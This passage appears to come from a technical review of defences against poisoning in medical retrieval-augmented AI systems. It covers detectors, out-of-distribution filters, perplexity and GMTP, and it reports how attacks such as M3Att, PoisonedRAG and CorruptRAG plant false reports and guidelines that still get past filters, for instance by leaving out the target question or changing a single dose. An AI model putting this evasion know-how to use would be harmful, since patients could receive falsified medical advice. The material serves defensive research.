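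**Training on processed images** restores much of the lost ranking performance. Shahriyar and colleagues trained a second DINOv3 classifier on five versions of each image, including JPEG at quality 75 and shrinking to 128 pixels. Combined with recalibration, this training raised the average detection rate on SynthCheX across all 13 conditions to 89.3%, from 73.8% with recalibration alone, and lowered false alarms from 5.9% to 4.6%. The second classifier also did much better on two kinds of processing that were not in its training, JPEG at quality 50 and shrinking to 64 pixels.

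Choosing the right threshold for this classifier still requires knowing how an image was processed. With one threshold for all formats, it flagged 614 of 1,000 genuine images at quality 50. A file may not show how it was processed, for example if someone compressed an X-ray and then saved it in an uncompressed format. The extra training did not solve the problem of a new hospital either, since the classifier still flagged 51.5% of Open-I images. Switching to the medical encoder reduced these false alarms far more. Training on genuine images from several hospitals would address the probable cause more directly, but the study did not test this.

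**Training on several generators** reduces the number of synthetic images a classifier misses. With equal numbers of training images, a classifier trained only on Cheff missed 311 of 5,000 SynthCheX images, and one trained only on SynthCheX missed 114 of 1,000 Cheff images. A classifier trained on half as many images from each missed none of the 6,000 and falsely flagged 5.8% of the NIH X-rays. Both generators were in its training data, so this test doesn't measure how many images it would miss from a new one. Adding generators also doesn't train the classifier to recognize genuine X-rays from other hospitals.

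## Out-of-distribution filtering

Out-of-distribution (OOD) filtering, the third image check that Zuo and colleagues recommend, measures how far each new entry lies from a reference set of entries that the hospital trusts. As with a trace detector, the hospital can use conformal p-values to set the threshold. The filter needs only genuine images, whereas a classifier that separates real X-rays from generated ones needs examples of both. The DINOv3 version of such a classifier, by Shahriyar and colleagues, mistook most genuine X-rays from another hospital for generated ones.

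An entry can differ from the reference set without being generated or false. In a corpus of chest X-rays, a genuine foot X-ray with a correct report is out of distribution, while a generated X-ray of an ordinary chest, or a genuine one with a false report, may fall within the distribution.

### Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. For example, if k = 3 and the three closest trusted X-rays are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.4. With k above 1, a single odd reference image can't make a similar new image look normal. But if the reference set has only two X-rays of a rare disease, a new case that closely matches both may still get a high score, because its third neighbour shows something else.

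Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new embedding z lies from the average trusted embedding μ, and takes into account how much the trusted embeddings vary in that direction:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. For example, if embeddings have two numbers, with μ = (0, 0) and Σ = diag(4, 1), the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The point (4, 0) has D² = 4²/4 = 4, so D = 2. The point (0, 3) has D² = 3²/1 = 9, so D = 3. A threshold of 2.5 would flag (0, 3) and pass (4, 0), even though (0, 3) is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, because trusted entries rarely lie that far out in its direction.

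A single centre works badly if the images form separate groups. If frontal X-rays cluster around (−5, 0) and side views around (5, 0), their average may lie in the empty space between the two clusters, and an image there would get a score of 0. Developers therefore often compute one centre per class and use the distance to the closest centre as the score.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and D² for trusted entries averages about the number of dimensions, so thresholds are much higher than in the example. A covariance matrix for 512 dimensions has 131,328 separate values to estimate, and it has no inverse unless the reference set has more than 512 images. This makes it hard to build a separate Mahalanobis filter for a small group of patients.

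*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a system for diagnosing chest X-rays that computes four different scores for each image and flags the image if any score crosses its threshold. The diagnostic model labelled a foot X-ray "No finding", but the image's Mahalanobis score was 71.65, above the threshold of 55.56. Combining the scores catches more unusual images but can also raise more false alarms. If each score had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system could flag up to 20% of genuine images.

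### Which shifts the filters detect

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 out-of-distribution detection methods on 14 medical datasets. The reference images are tissue slides, frames from gallbladder surgery videos, and brain MRI scans. For each type, the paper tests whether the methods can detect images that differ from the reference images by increasing amounts.

The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance level. The confidence method treats an image as unusual if a diagnostic classifier's prediction has low confidence. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, while the plain Mahalanobis method uses only one layer near the end.

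| Reference | Images to detect | MDSEns | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Other scanners | 99.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 53.4 |
| Tissue | Other cancers, some from dogs | 91.8 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| Tissue | Other cell samples and stains | 100.0 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| Surgery | Smoke in the picture | 65.1 | 56.0 | 34.1 | 32.0 |
| Surgery | Other operations and instruments | 97.1 | 76.5 | 55.4 | 50.2 |
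| Surgery | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | 98.5 | 51.5 | 37.8 | 32.5 |
| Brain MRI | Another scanner or MRI sequence | 100.0 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 37.0 |
| Brain MRI | Stroke, brain tumour, CT scans | 99.5 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 53.5 |
| Brain MRI | Heart and abdomen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 |

Methods that measure distances between embeddings generally did better than those that use the classifier's confidence, partly because a classifier can be very confident about an unfamiliar image. When one classifier labelled video frames as showing a grasper (a surgical instrument), its average confidence was 79% on familiar videos and 94% on videos of a different operation with robotic instruments. Confidence-based methods tend to do better on ordinary photographs, so a developer can't rely on general benchmarks to choose a medical filter.

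Good performance on one kind of image is also a poor guide to performance on another. Nearest-neighbour distance was nearly perfect on brain scans but did worse than chance on bowel polyps and cataract surgery, usually scoring them as more typical than ordinary gallbladder surgery.

MDSEns had the best average, but Gutbrod and colleagues set its layer weights using examples of both ordinary and unusual images, and a hospital does not know in advance what unusual images it will receive. Much of its success also came from detecting differences in scanners and staining. It did much worse on a set of slides that showed a different cell type but matched the reference slides in species, scanner and institution. An attacker who plants images from the hospital's usual scanner would not create the differences that MDSEns detects best.

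Detection was harder with retinal photographs. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, tried to detect ultra-wide-field images, which show more of the retina than a standard photograph. A vision-language model's confidence score had an AUROC of 42.4%. Their method, which also compares each image with averages of recent images the model classified confidently, raised this to 66.3%. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance reached 70.8% and 68.6% using labelled reference images.

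On chest X-rays and tissue slides, the same method reached 90.4% and 84.2% for comparable changes in image appearance, but it reached only 62.7% for retinal diseases outside the reference classes. When only 10% of the incoming retinal photographs were of the familiar kind, its AUROC for ultra-wide-field images fell to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. A method that updates its averages from new images would also be risky in a poisoned corpus, because planted images that the model classifies confidently would enter those averages.

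A change in X-ray view is much easier to detect because it alters the whole image. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) separated side views from frontal views with 97.5% accuracy.

How well a filter detects a small addition to an image depends partly on what the addition looks like. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, added squares covering 1% of the image to chest X-rays. They tested a Mahalanobis filter with a model that diagnoses an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray. The filter's AUROC was on average 6.31% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

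Anthony and colleagues then tested 40 methods on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts in them. Embedding-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour of these objects did not resemble the lesions, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based methods. The covariance matrix may explain this difference. In the two-number example, a shift of 4 along the first axis counts as only 2 because trusted entries vary a lot along it. Colour changes tended to lie along high-variance directions, so even a large change added little to the score. Removing those directions from the embeddings narrowed the gap, which supports this explanation.

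### A poisoned image near the centre of a cluster

An out-of-distribution filter can work only if bad entries lie further out than most good ones. But in plots by Yang and colleagues, the poisoned images in M3Att lie inside or right beside the densest parts of the clusters of genuine images.

In the two-number example, a poisoned image with the embedding (0.2, 0.1) would have D² = 0.2²/4 + 0.1²/1 = 0.02, so D would be about 0.14. If the genuine images follow a bell curve in both directions, about 99% of them have a larger D. Any threshold low enough to flag the poisoned image would also flag nearly the whole corpus.

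With hundreds of dimensions, however, an image can be suspiciously close to the centre, because every genuine image differs from the average in many small ways that add up. For 512 dimensions and normally distributed variation, D² averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so a genuine image would almost never score below 400. A filter could therefore flag very low scores as well as very high ones. It is unclear whether this would catch M3Att, because the plots reduce the embeddings to two dimensions and do not show whether the poisoned images lie closer to the centre than genuine ones.

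### Filters tested against M3Att

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on IU-Xray with CLIP as the retriever. The table shows the retrieval attack success rate in percent for the top 1, 3 and 5 entries.

| Filter | What it removes | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.56 | 60.69 | 75.87 |
| Image clustering | Dense clusters of very similar images, and sparse clusters of outliers | 30.88 | 57.89 | 72.94 |
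| Text clustering | The same kinds of cluster among the reports | 33.33 | 61.83 | 75.87 |
| Image-text consistency | Pairs whose image and text embeddings are too far apart | 29.87 | 50.78 | 57.89 |
| Perplexity filtering | Text with wording that a language model rates as improbable | 30.72 | 62.82 | 74.13 |
| Anomaly detection | Outliers among the retrieved entries | 29.56 | 62.36 | 74.13 |
| High-score truncation | Entries that are unusually similar to the query | 25.17 | 58.89 | 70.44 |
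| Low-score thresholding | Entries that are not similar enough to the query | 32.56 | 58.89 | 73.21 |

Image clustering and anomaly detection, the two filters that look for unusual images, lowered the top-5 rate by only 2.93 and 1.74 points, as one would expect if the poisoned images look typical.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against every filter, but some filters reduce it more than others. Image-text consistency lowered the top-5 rate by 18 points, perhaps because it compares an entry's image with its own report and doesn't depend on the image being unusual. For a system that uses only the highest-ranked entry, high-score truncation was the most effective, lowering the top-1 rate from 32.56% to 25.17%. However, it may also remove the genuine case most like the patient, which is likely to have an unusually high similarity score too.

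Some filters slightly increased the attack's success. With text clustering, for example, the top-1 rate rose from 32.56% to 33.33%, probably because the filter removed genuine entries that had ranked above poisoned ones. A change this small could also be noise.

The table does not show how many genuine entries each filter removed, so it cannot show which filter is best. Deleting the entire corpus would also reduce the attack's success to zero. Yang and colleagues planted 40 entries and kept them below 1% of the corpus, so the corpus had more than 4,000 entries. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a filter would remove about 200 genuine entries from a corpus of that size, or five for each poisoned entry even if it caught all 40.

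### Entries that appear for too many queries

A poisoned image near the centre of a cluster may look ordinary, but the retriever has to return it unusually often for the attack to work. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses this frequency to find poisoned entries. The program runs many sample queries and counts how often each entry appears in the top-k results. An entry that appears for a very large share of queries is a hub.

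The program compares each count with the median, because a strong hub distorts the average. Suppose five entries appear 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 times. The average is 9.6 and the standard deviation is 15.2, so the hub is only 2 standard deviations above the average. The median is 2 and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, is 1, so the hub is 38 median absolute deviations above the median. The program also checks whether an entry appears for unrelated groups of queries, since a normal entry mostly appears for queries about its own subject.

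In tests on general collections, including photographs of food and everyday scenes, the program found 90% of the planted hubs when it flagged 0.2% of all entries, and all of them when it flagged 0.4%. A scan of the whole collection missed some hubs that affected only one subject, but separate scans of each subject found them all. A hospital could similarly scan by body part and view.

M3Att might be harder to catch because it spreads its effect over 40 entries. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, a poisoned image reached the top five for 5% of queries, far below the 20% to 50% that Habler and colleagues give for typical hubs. But in a corpus of 4,000 entries, the average entry reaches the top five for 5/4,000, or 0.125%, of queries, so this image appeared 40 times as often as average. Flagging 0.2% of the 4,000 entries would catch at most 8 of the 40, so the hospital would have to allow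 more alerts. Genuine X-rays can also be natural hubs. Neither team tested the program against M3Att.

### Children, rare diseases and unfamiliar scanners

Genuine scans can look abnormal simply because the reference set has few others like them. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children's images make up under 1% of the public NIH and MIMIC-CXR collections and about 3% of PadChest. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes children's chests as more barrel-shaped than adults', with smaller lung volumes. Infants also have a higher diaphragm and a heart that is large relative to the chest.

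Some researchers want a filter to detect these differences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* uses the NIH collection as its reference set and treats children's X-rays as out-of-distribution. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a diagnostic model for adults from reading a child's X-ray. In a retrieval corpus, the same filter could remove the cases that a doctor treating a child needs most.

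An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 genuine X-rays, of which 100 show children. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 500 of them. These could include all 100 children's X-rays and 400 of the 9,900 adult ones, or about 4%. Conformal p-values would not prevent this, because they control the average false-alarm rate over all genuine images, not the rate for each group.

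Researchers also often treat rare diseases as out-of-distribution cases to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories (2025)* uses diseases missing from the training data as its harder test. In *LoGex*, Müller and Hein (2024) detect rare tissue types as out of distribution because there are too few examples to classify them well, and they improved detection with only ten samples per rare type. According to *MARVEL (2026)*, such methods can fail to distinguish a lack of data from a real difference, so that rare but known classes resemble unknown ones.

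The images to detect in *OpenMIBOOD* are mostly genuine too, so a filter with a high AUROC there can remove genuine images from a corpus. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 97.7% for the group with strokes, brain tumours and CT scans. The reference set contained only healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease, so a filter based on it would flag many genuine images from stroke patients. Similarly, MDSEns almost perfectly distinguished tissue slides made with other scanners from the reference slides, so it could reject most of the slides from a hospital's new scanner.

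A hospital can reduce these false alarms by comparing each scan with a reference set for the same age group, view and scanner. This requires correct records and enough trusted images in every group. An attacker could also mislabel a planted scan to place it in the group with the loosest threshold. For very rare diseases, the hospital may have no comparable images.

### Measured false alarms by patient group

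None of these benchmarks measures how a filter's false-alarm rate changes with disease rarity. Some evidence covers sex, age and race, but most of it comes from related tasks.

The closest match to this topic is *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging (2025)*, which tests programs that look for abnormal areas in brain scans. On scans of healthy people, every program had a higher false-positive rate for men than for women. Age and sex bias was generally smaller in the more accurate programs, so improving accuracy may reduce it.

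*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models (2026)* tested 117 diagnostic models for chest X-rays with one threshold for all patients. In the median model, the false positive rate was 21 percentage points higher for the racial group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. One model wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 34% of Asian patients and 11% of Hispanic or Latino patients.

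The racial differences in false positives were statistically significant in all 117 models, but differences in AUROC were significant in only 40. A model can therefore rank images about equally well within each group and still produce very different false-positive rates. The comparison combined patients from several hospitals, so differences between hospitals may account for part of the gap. These models diagnose disease rather than measure how unusual an image is, but an OOD filter with one threshold for everyone could have the same problem.

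*Unmasking the Chameleons (2023)* tested whether OOD methods could distinguish patients by sex or ethnicity in eICU, a collection of intensive care records. Every method had an AUROC close to 50%, which suggests that a filter built on one group would not flag the other much more often. This result may not apply to scans, which show body size and shape much more clearly than eICU's tables of patient data.

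## Detecting poisoned documents from wording and embeddings

Many medical corpora contain guidelines and papers rather than images, so a hospital has to find poisoned documents from the text alone. Researchers have tested three signals that need no medical knowledge, though a false document can look normal on all three. The signals are how predictable a document's wording is, how natural the words are that raise its retrieval score, and where its embedding lies.

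### Perplexity

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities for a document of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A text's perplexity is higher when the model gives its words lower probabilities. In a made-up example, a model gives the four words "the effusion is massive" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or 3.2. If an attacker changes "massive" to "moderate", which has a probability of 0.2, the sentence becomes false but its perplexity falls to 2.7. A meaningless last word with a probability of 0.00001 would raise the perplexity to 32.

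Perplexity therefore works best on text that a program has optimised for the retriever. One such program, HotFlip, repeatedly swaps tokens to bring a document's embedding closer to that of a target question. One document it produced begins "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign stadiumlium skinned" and continues with a readable claim about school uniforms. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed every document with a perplexity above 200, as measured by the language model GPT-2. This filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved poisoned documents from two HotFlip attacks. It removed between 2.1% and 86.7% of those from AdvDecoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose more natural tokens. The AdvDecoding figure varied with the collection and the retriever.

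A short garbled passage can also be hard to detect from the perplexity of a long document. If the first 10 tokens of a 200-token document have a perplexity of 20,000 and the other 190 have a perplexity of 20, the whole document has a perplexity of only 28. Measured separately, the first half has a perplexity of 40 and the second half 20. Partly for this reason, RAGuard, the detector in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), measures perplexity in chunks. It also checks how similar the text is to the query.

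### Fluent falsehoods

One version of PoisonedRAG, a widely used text attack, uses no optimised tokens. The attacker copies the target question and adds a false passage written by a language model. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a perplexity filter on the original passages from this attack, which target general-knowledge questions. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of perplexity for genuine retrieved documents, and the filter caught none of the poisoned ones.

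The AUROC in that test was 0.773, so the poisoned passages were on average somewhat more surprising than genuine ones. But *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.12 from the original PoisonedRAG study, so the poisoned text there was usually less surprising. Differences in the scoring model and the choice of genuine documents may explain the disagreement. A hospital can't assume that poisoned text will fall on a particular side of its threshold.

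Other tests in 2026 found the same problem:

- *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.548 on one general collection and 0.760 on another. In the first, genuine documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones stayed close to 12.2. On financial texts, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones.
- *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compared 300 user posts with poisoned text appended to 300 genuine posts of similar length. The poisoned posts had lower perplexity, so a filter for surprising text would discard genuine posts first.
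- *CamoDocs* (2026) tested four attacks behind a perplexity filter, and all of them still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The most successful was CorruptRAG, which plants a single document and presents the false answer as the latest information.

*CamoDocs* tested a very lenient perplexity filter. To avoid false alarms, it set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine retrieved document. On one collection, this was a log-perplexity of 9.93. If that is a natural logarithm, the threshold was a perplexity of about 20,500, roughly a hundred times the one Kim and colleagues used. A stricter threshold might have stopped some of the attacks, but it would not help where the planted text is more fluent than the genuine text.

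An attack that changes only one number, such as copying a dosing guideline and changing 5 mg to 50 mg, is even harder to detect. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that combines five signals, including suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions between documents, but acknowledges that none of them detects a changed value in otherwise normal text. A perplexity filter also made almost no difference against the subtly false X-ray reports in M3Att.

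### GMTP

Averaging over a whole document can hide a few strange words, so GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) checks only the words that matter most to the retriever. Kim and colleagues run it on each retrieved document as follows:

1. For each token t, calculate how strongly a small change to its embedding eₜ would affect the similarity between the query q and the document d:

gₜ = ‖∂ sim(q, d) / ∂eₜ‖

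2. Keep up to 10 tokens with the highest values, provided they are above the document's average.
3. Hide each of these tokens in turn and have BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, calculate the probability of the original token from the words on both sides.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities to get the document's P-score.
5. Remove the document if its P-score is below a threshold.

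To set the threshold, Kim and colleagues average the P-scores of relevant documents for 1,000 sample queries and multiply the result by 0.1. On one collection the average was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225. In a made-up example, a genuine document whose five lowest probabilities are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 has a P-score of 0.134, so the filter keeps it. A document whose five lowest are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.001 has a P-score of 0.0004, so the filter removes it.

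Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on three general collections, against the HotFlip version of PoisonedRAG, another HotFlip attack called Phantom, and AdvDecoding. GMTP removed between 95.7% and 100% of the retrieved poisoned documents across three retrievers. Unlike the perplexity filter, it also worked on AdvDecoding. AdvDecoding's documents read more naturally, but they still need words that raise the retrieval score, and BERT gave these words very low probabilities.

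The false-alarm rate was between 2.3% and 5.1%, but this may understate how much the filter harms retrieval. On one clean collection, GMTP lowered a score for how well the system ranks relevant documents by a quarter, from 0.515 to 0.386. Kim and colleagues note that relevant documents can contain rare but important words. In medicine, these could be the names of drugs, genes or uncommon diseases, which a general-purpose model like BERT may rate as improbable. Kim and colleagues did not test a medical corpus, so a hospital would need to measure the effect on retrieval before using the filter.

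They also did not test false documents written naturally, without any optimisation. The closest result comes from PoisonedRAG documents that were readable falsehoods except for one optimised token. GMTP removed 50% to 70% of those that the retriever returned.

Optimising fewer tokens makes a poisoned document harder to retrieve, but it can leave more poisoned documents in the results after filtering. On one collection, the full attack got 773 of its 1,000 documents into the top 10, and GMTP removed practically all of them. The one-token version got only 282 into the top 10, but about 140 remained after filtering.

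A related method in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) hides one stretch of a document at a time and recalculates its similarity to the query. If the similarity drops sharply, the method ignores that stretch when it reranks the document. This reduces the advantage of a planted phrase without deleting the document. But in a genuine paper about a rare disease, hiding the disease's name could also cause a sharp drop.

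### Why the length of an embedding fails

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, studied an attack that needs no optimised tokens. The attacker copies a medical question and appends any text he wants the system to retrieve. The researchers tested 225 combinations of three corpora (textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, and about 2 million PubMed abstracts), three retrievers, five sets of medical questions and five kinds of appended text. Depending on the combination, the poisoned document ranked in the top two results for 58% to 100% of the questions.

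The attacker does not need the exact wording of a question. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries in a smaller test, the success rate was still between 52% and 98%.

The attack works because appending unrelated text mostly moves the embedding at right angles to the question. If f(q) is the embedding of the question and v is the shift caused by the appended text, then:

f(q) · (f(q) + v) = f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

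Suppose the question has the embedding (3, 0) and the appended text adds (0, 2), putting the poisoned document at (3, 2). Its dot product with the question is 9, the same as the question's dot product with itself. A genuine document at (1, 3.5) has a dot product of only 3, so the poisoned one ranks higher. The angle between the question and the genuine document is 74°. Using the retriever Contriever, Xian and colleagues measured an average angle of about 70° between medical questions and the genuine documents retrieved for them. At such wide angles, an attacker can add text that moves a poisoned document's embedding well away from the question's and still have it outrank genuine documents.

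Some earlier defences flagged documents with unusually long embeddings. A longer embedding can produce a larger dot product, and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) says these defences were based on the observation that poisoned texts often have longer embeddings. But both documents in the example above have an embedding length of about 3.6, so this check cannot tell them apart.

Xian and colleagues found that checking each embedding's length detected less than 50% of the poisoned documents with MedCPT, a biomedical retriever, and SPECTER, a scientific one. With Contriever it detected over 95%, probably because Contriever gives longer documents longer embeddings and the poisoned documents differed from the genuine ones in word count. An attacker could avoid detection by matching the usual word count. The check is also useless in systems that scale every embedding to length 1.

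Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between retrievers on general text. Checking the length removed at least 95% of poisoned documents with Contriever, but at most 13.4% with DPR.

### The detector by Xian and colleagues

Xian and colleagues replace length with Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where genuine documents vary little. The hospital first collects genuine documents that answer the questions it wants to protect. Suppose their embeddings average (1, 3.5), with a variance of 0.04 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The poisoned document at (3, 2) then has D² = 2²/0.04 + 1.5²/1 = 102.25, so its distance from the average is about 10, even though its length is normal.

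With hundreds of dimensions, the covariance matrix S can be impossible to invert reliably. Xian and colleagues therefore mix it with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ = (1 − β)S + β (tr S / d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr S is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and β is between 0 and 1. A large β would erase the differences between directions that the detector relies on. In one set of tests, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 lowered the detection rate from 99% to between 95% and 98%.

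The detector caught over 98% of the poisoned documents with MedCPT and SPECTER, and over 95% with Contriever. It also caught over 95% of the poisoned documents from PoisonedRAG. Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the genuine reference documents, so about 5% of those are falsely flagged. They do not report a false-alarm rate for new genuine documents, and that rate could be higher because the detector was fitted to the reference documents.

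The appended text was fluent, but much of it, including a fictional student's contact details and a false claim about the colour people wear on a Dutch holiday, had nothing to do with medicine. Some documents contained made-up diagnoses, which are closer to a real clinical attack. But in the main tests, every poisoned document began with the target question. A genuine paper with one altered result would probably keep nearly the same embedding, so this detector would likely miss it.

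### Tests on a medical corpus

No one appears to have independently replicated this detector on a clinical corpus. Kumar and Sahaym come closest with a small test of other detectors on a corpus of 21,000 documents from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions and abstracts. One of those detectors, DRS, also uses the covariance of genuine embeddings, but it measures shifts only in the directions where those embeddings vary least.

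The false medical passages were generated with the PoisonedRAG template, and longer versions were made by adding sentences from genuine documents. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates in percent. TrustRAG removes tight clusters of similar documents from the retrieved results. The last two rows are simple checks included for comparison.

| Detector | Original: detected | Original: false alarms | Lengthened: detected | Lengthened: false alarms |
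|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 93.8 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 0.3 |
| RAGuard | 100.0 | 11.5 | 48.1 | 10.3 |
| DRS | 30.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 100.0 | 1.4 | 21.9 | 1.7 |
| Word count only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Search for the exact question | 100.0 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 0.4 |

Counting words caught every original poisoned passage without a false alarm, because all of them were shorter than nearly all genuine documents. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show that a detector can recognise false medical content. After the poisoned passages were lengthened, the retriever still returned 84% of them, but most of the detectors missed far more than before.

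Perplexity worked much better on the original medical passages than on PoisonedRAG's general-knowledge passages, where it caught none. Kumar and Sahaym attribute this to the way they generated the medical text, which made it less natural than PoisonedRAG's. The difference does not mean that medical falsehoods are easier to detect.

Searching for the exact question still caught lengthened poisoned documents, but an attacker can leave the question out. When Kumar and Sahaym removed it from PoisonedRAG's general-knowledge passages, 93% of the passages were still retrieved, and RAGuard's detection rate fell from 80.9% to 23.7%. Mohanty and colleagues removed the question and added a plausible title, and all 500 of their test documents passed the first filter in their system. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same attack without a defence.

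TrustRAG relies on a different weakness of PoisonedRAG, which plants five passages for each question that are similar enough to form a cluster. An attack like CorruptRAG plants only one document per question, so there is no such cluster for TrustRAG to detect.

The test most relevant to medicine used genuine passages with only the target fact changed and their length matched to the rest of the corpus. The retriever still returned 95.8% of them. A detector trained by Kumar and Sahaym caught all of the original poisoned passages but none of these edited ones.

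Their evaluation used only 40 medical questions and one small retriever, and they rebuilt most of the published detectors, including DRS, from their descriptions. Their first version of DRS learned from 199 genuine documents, too few for 384-dimensional embeddings, and wrongly flagged 94.5% of the genuine medical documents. With more documents, the rate fell to 3.5%, still above the intended 1%. The low detection rate for the rebuilt DRS is therefore a reason to retest the original detector by Xian and colleagues, but not evidence that it fails.

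### Text written with AI

Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document, not whether it is poisoned. Some flag unusually predictable text, which has low perplexity, rather than text with high perplexity. This might catch some fluent planted documents, but *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that removing low-perplexity text would also remove some of the most reliable genuine passages. Researchers who use a language model to correct their English may also make their papers more predictable without changing the findings.

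Even a detector that identified AI use perfectly would be a poor test of truth. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers, of which 100 are false, and 60 of the false papers were written with AI. The value of the detector then depends on how many honest authors use AI:

| Honest authors who use AI | Honest papers flagged | False papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
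| 1% | 99 | 60 | 38% |
| 30% | 2,970 | 60 | 2% |

AI authorship becomes a weaker sign that a paper is false as more honest authors use AI. In a made-up example where 1% of honest authors use AI, a flagged paper is 38 times as likely to be false as a paper picked at random. If 30% do, it is only twice as likely, and a hospital would have to check about 50 flagged papers to find one false one. A real detector would also sometimes misjudge whether AI wrote the text, which would usually make the result worse.

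In hospital records, where software already drafts some doctors' notes, honest use could be even more common and the signal weaker still.

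## Checking an entry's content against its image and against medical knowledge

Checks of wording and embeddings will usually miss a genuine paper with one altered result, so a hospital has to check the content itself. It can compare a report with its image, a claim with a medical reference, or a passage with other passages about the same question.

### Comparing a report with its image

The simplest check flags an X-ray and its report if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is too low. Such a filter lowered M3Att's top-5 attack success rate only from 75.87% to 57.89%.

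One reason is that changing a single word barely affects the score. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which roughly represent fluid around the lung, the side it is on and its amount. An X-ray with a massive effusion on the left has the embedding (0.9, 0.4, 0.2). Three reports might then score as follows:

| Report | Embedding | Similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Massive left pleural effusion | (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.000 |
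| Moderate left pleural effusion (false) | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| Massive pleural effusion (correct, but no side given) | (0.9, 0, 0.2) | 0.917 |

The false report scores higher than the correct but less detailed one, so any threshold that flagged the false report would also flag the correct one. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but a general score still mixes the severity of a finding with everything else in the report.

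An attacker can also optimise an entry to score well. Zuo and colleagues built pairs in which the image and report contradict each other but their embeddings stay close together. A hospital should therefore avoid screening entries with its retriever's encoder, because an attacker is most likely to have optimised against that encoder.

An entailment check tests whether a statement follows from the image, contradicts it, or does neither. It can judge each finding separately. One program extracts the findings from the report, a second model reads the same findings from the image, and the system compares the two lists:

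| Finding | In the report | Read from the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | present | present | agree |
| Side | left | left | agree |
| Size | moderate | massive | conflict |
| Collapsed lung | absent | absent | agree |

Three of the four items agree, so averaging them would hide the error. The system should flag the pair if any item conflicts, but false alarms then add up. If the image model misreads each of ten findings 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of correct reports will be flagged.

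Because radiologists often disagree about severity, a hospital could ignore differences of one grade on a scale of small, moderate, large and massive. It would still catch "moderate" written for "massive", but an attacker could avoid detection by writing "large" instead. A program that recorded only whether each finding was present would miss both changes. Neither the MedThreatRAG nor the M3Att experiments included a finding-by-finding check, so they give no detection rate for one.

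Some false statements do not contradict the image. When M3Att changes the advice from an immediate CT scan to a check in six months, a reviewer cannot tell from the X-ray which is right. Comparing the report with the image also fails if an attacker adds a nodule to the scan and describes it accurately in the report, because the two match.

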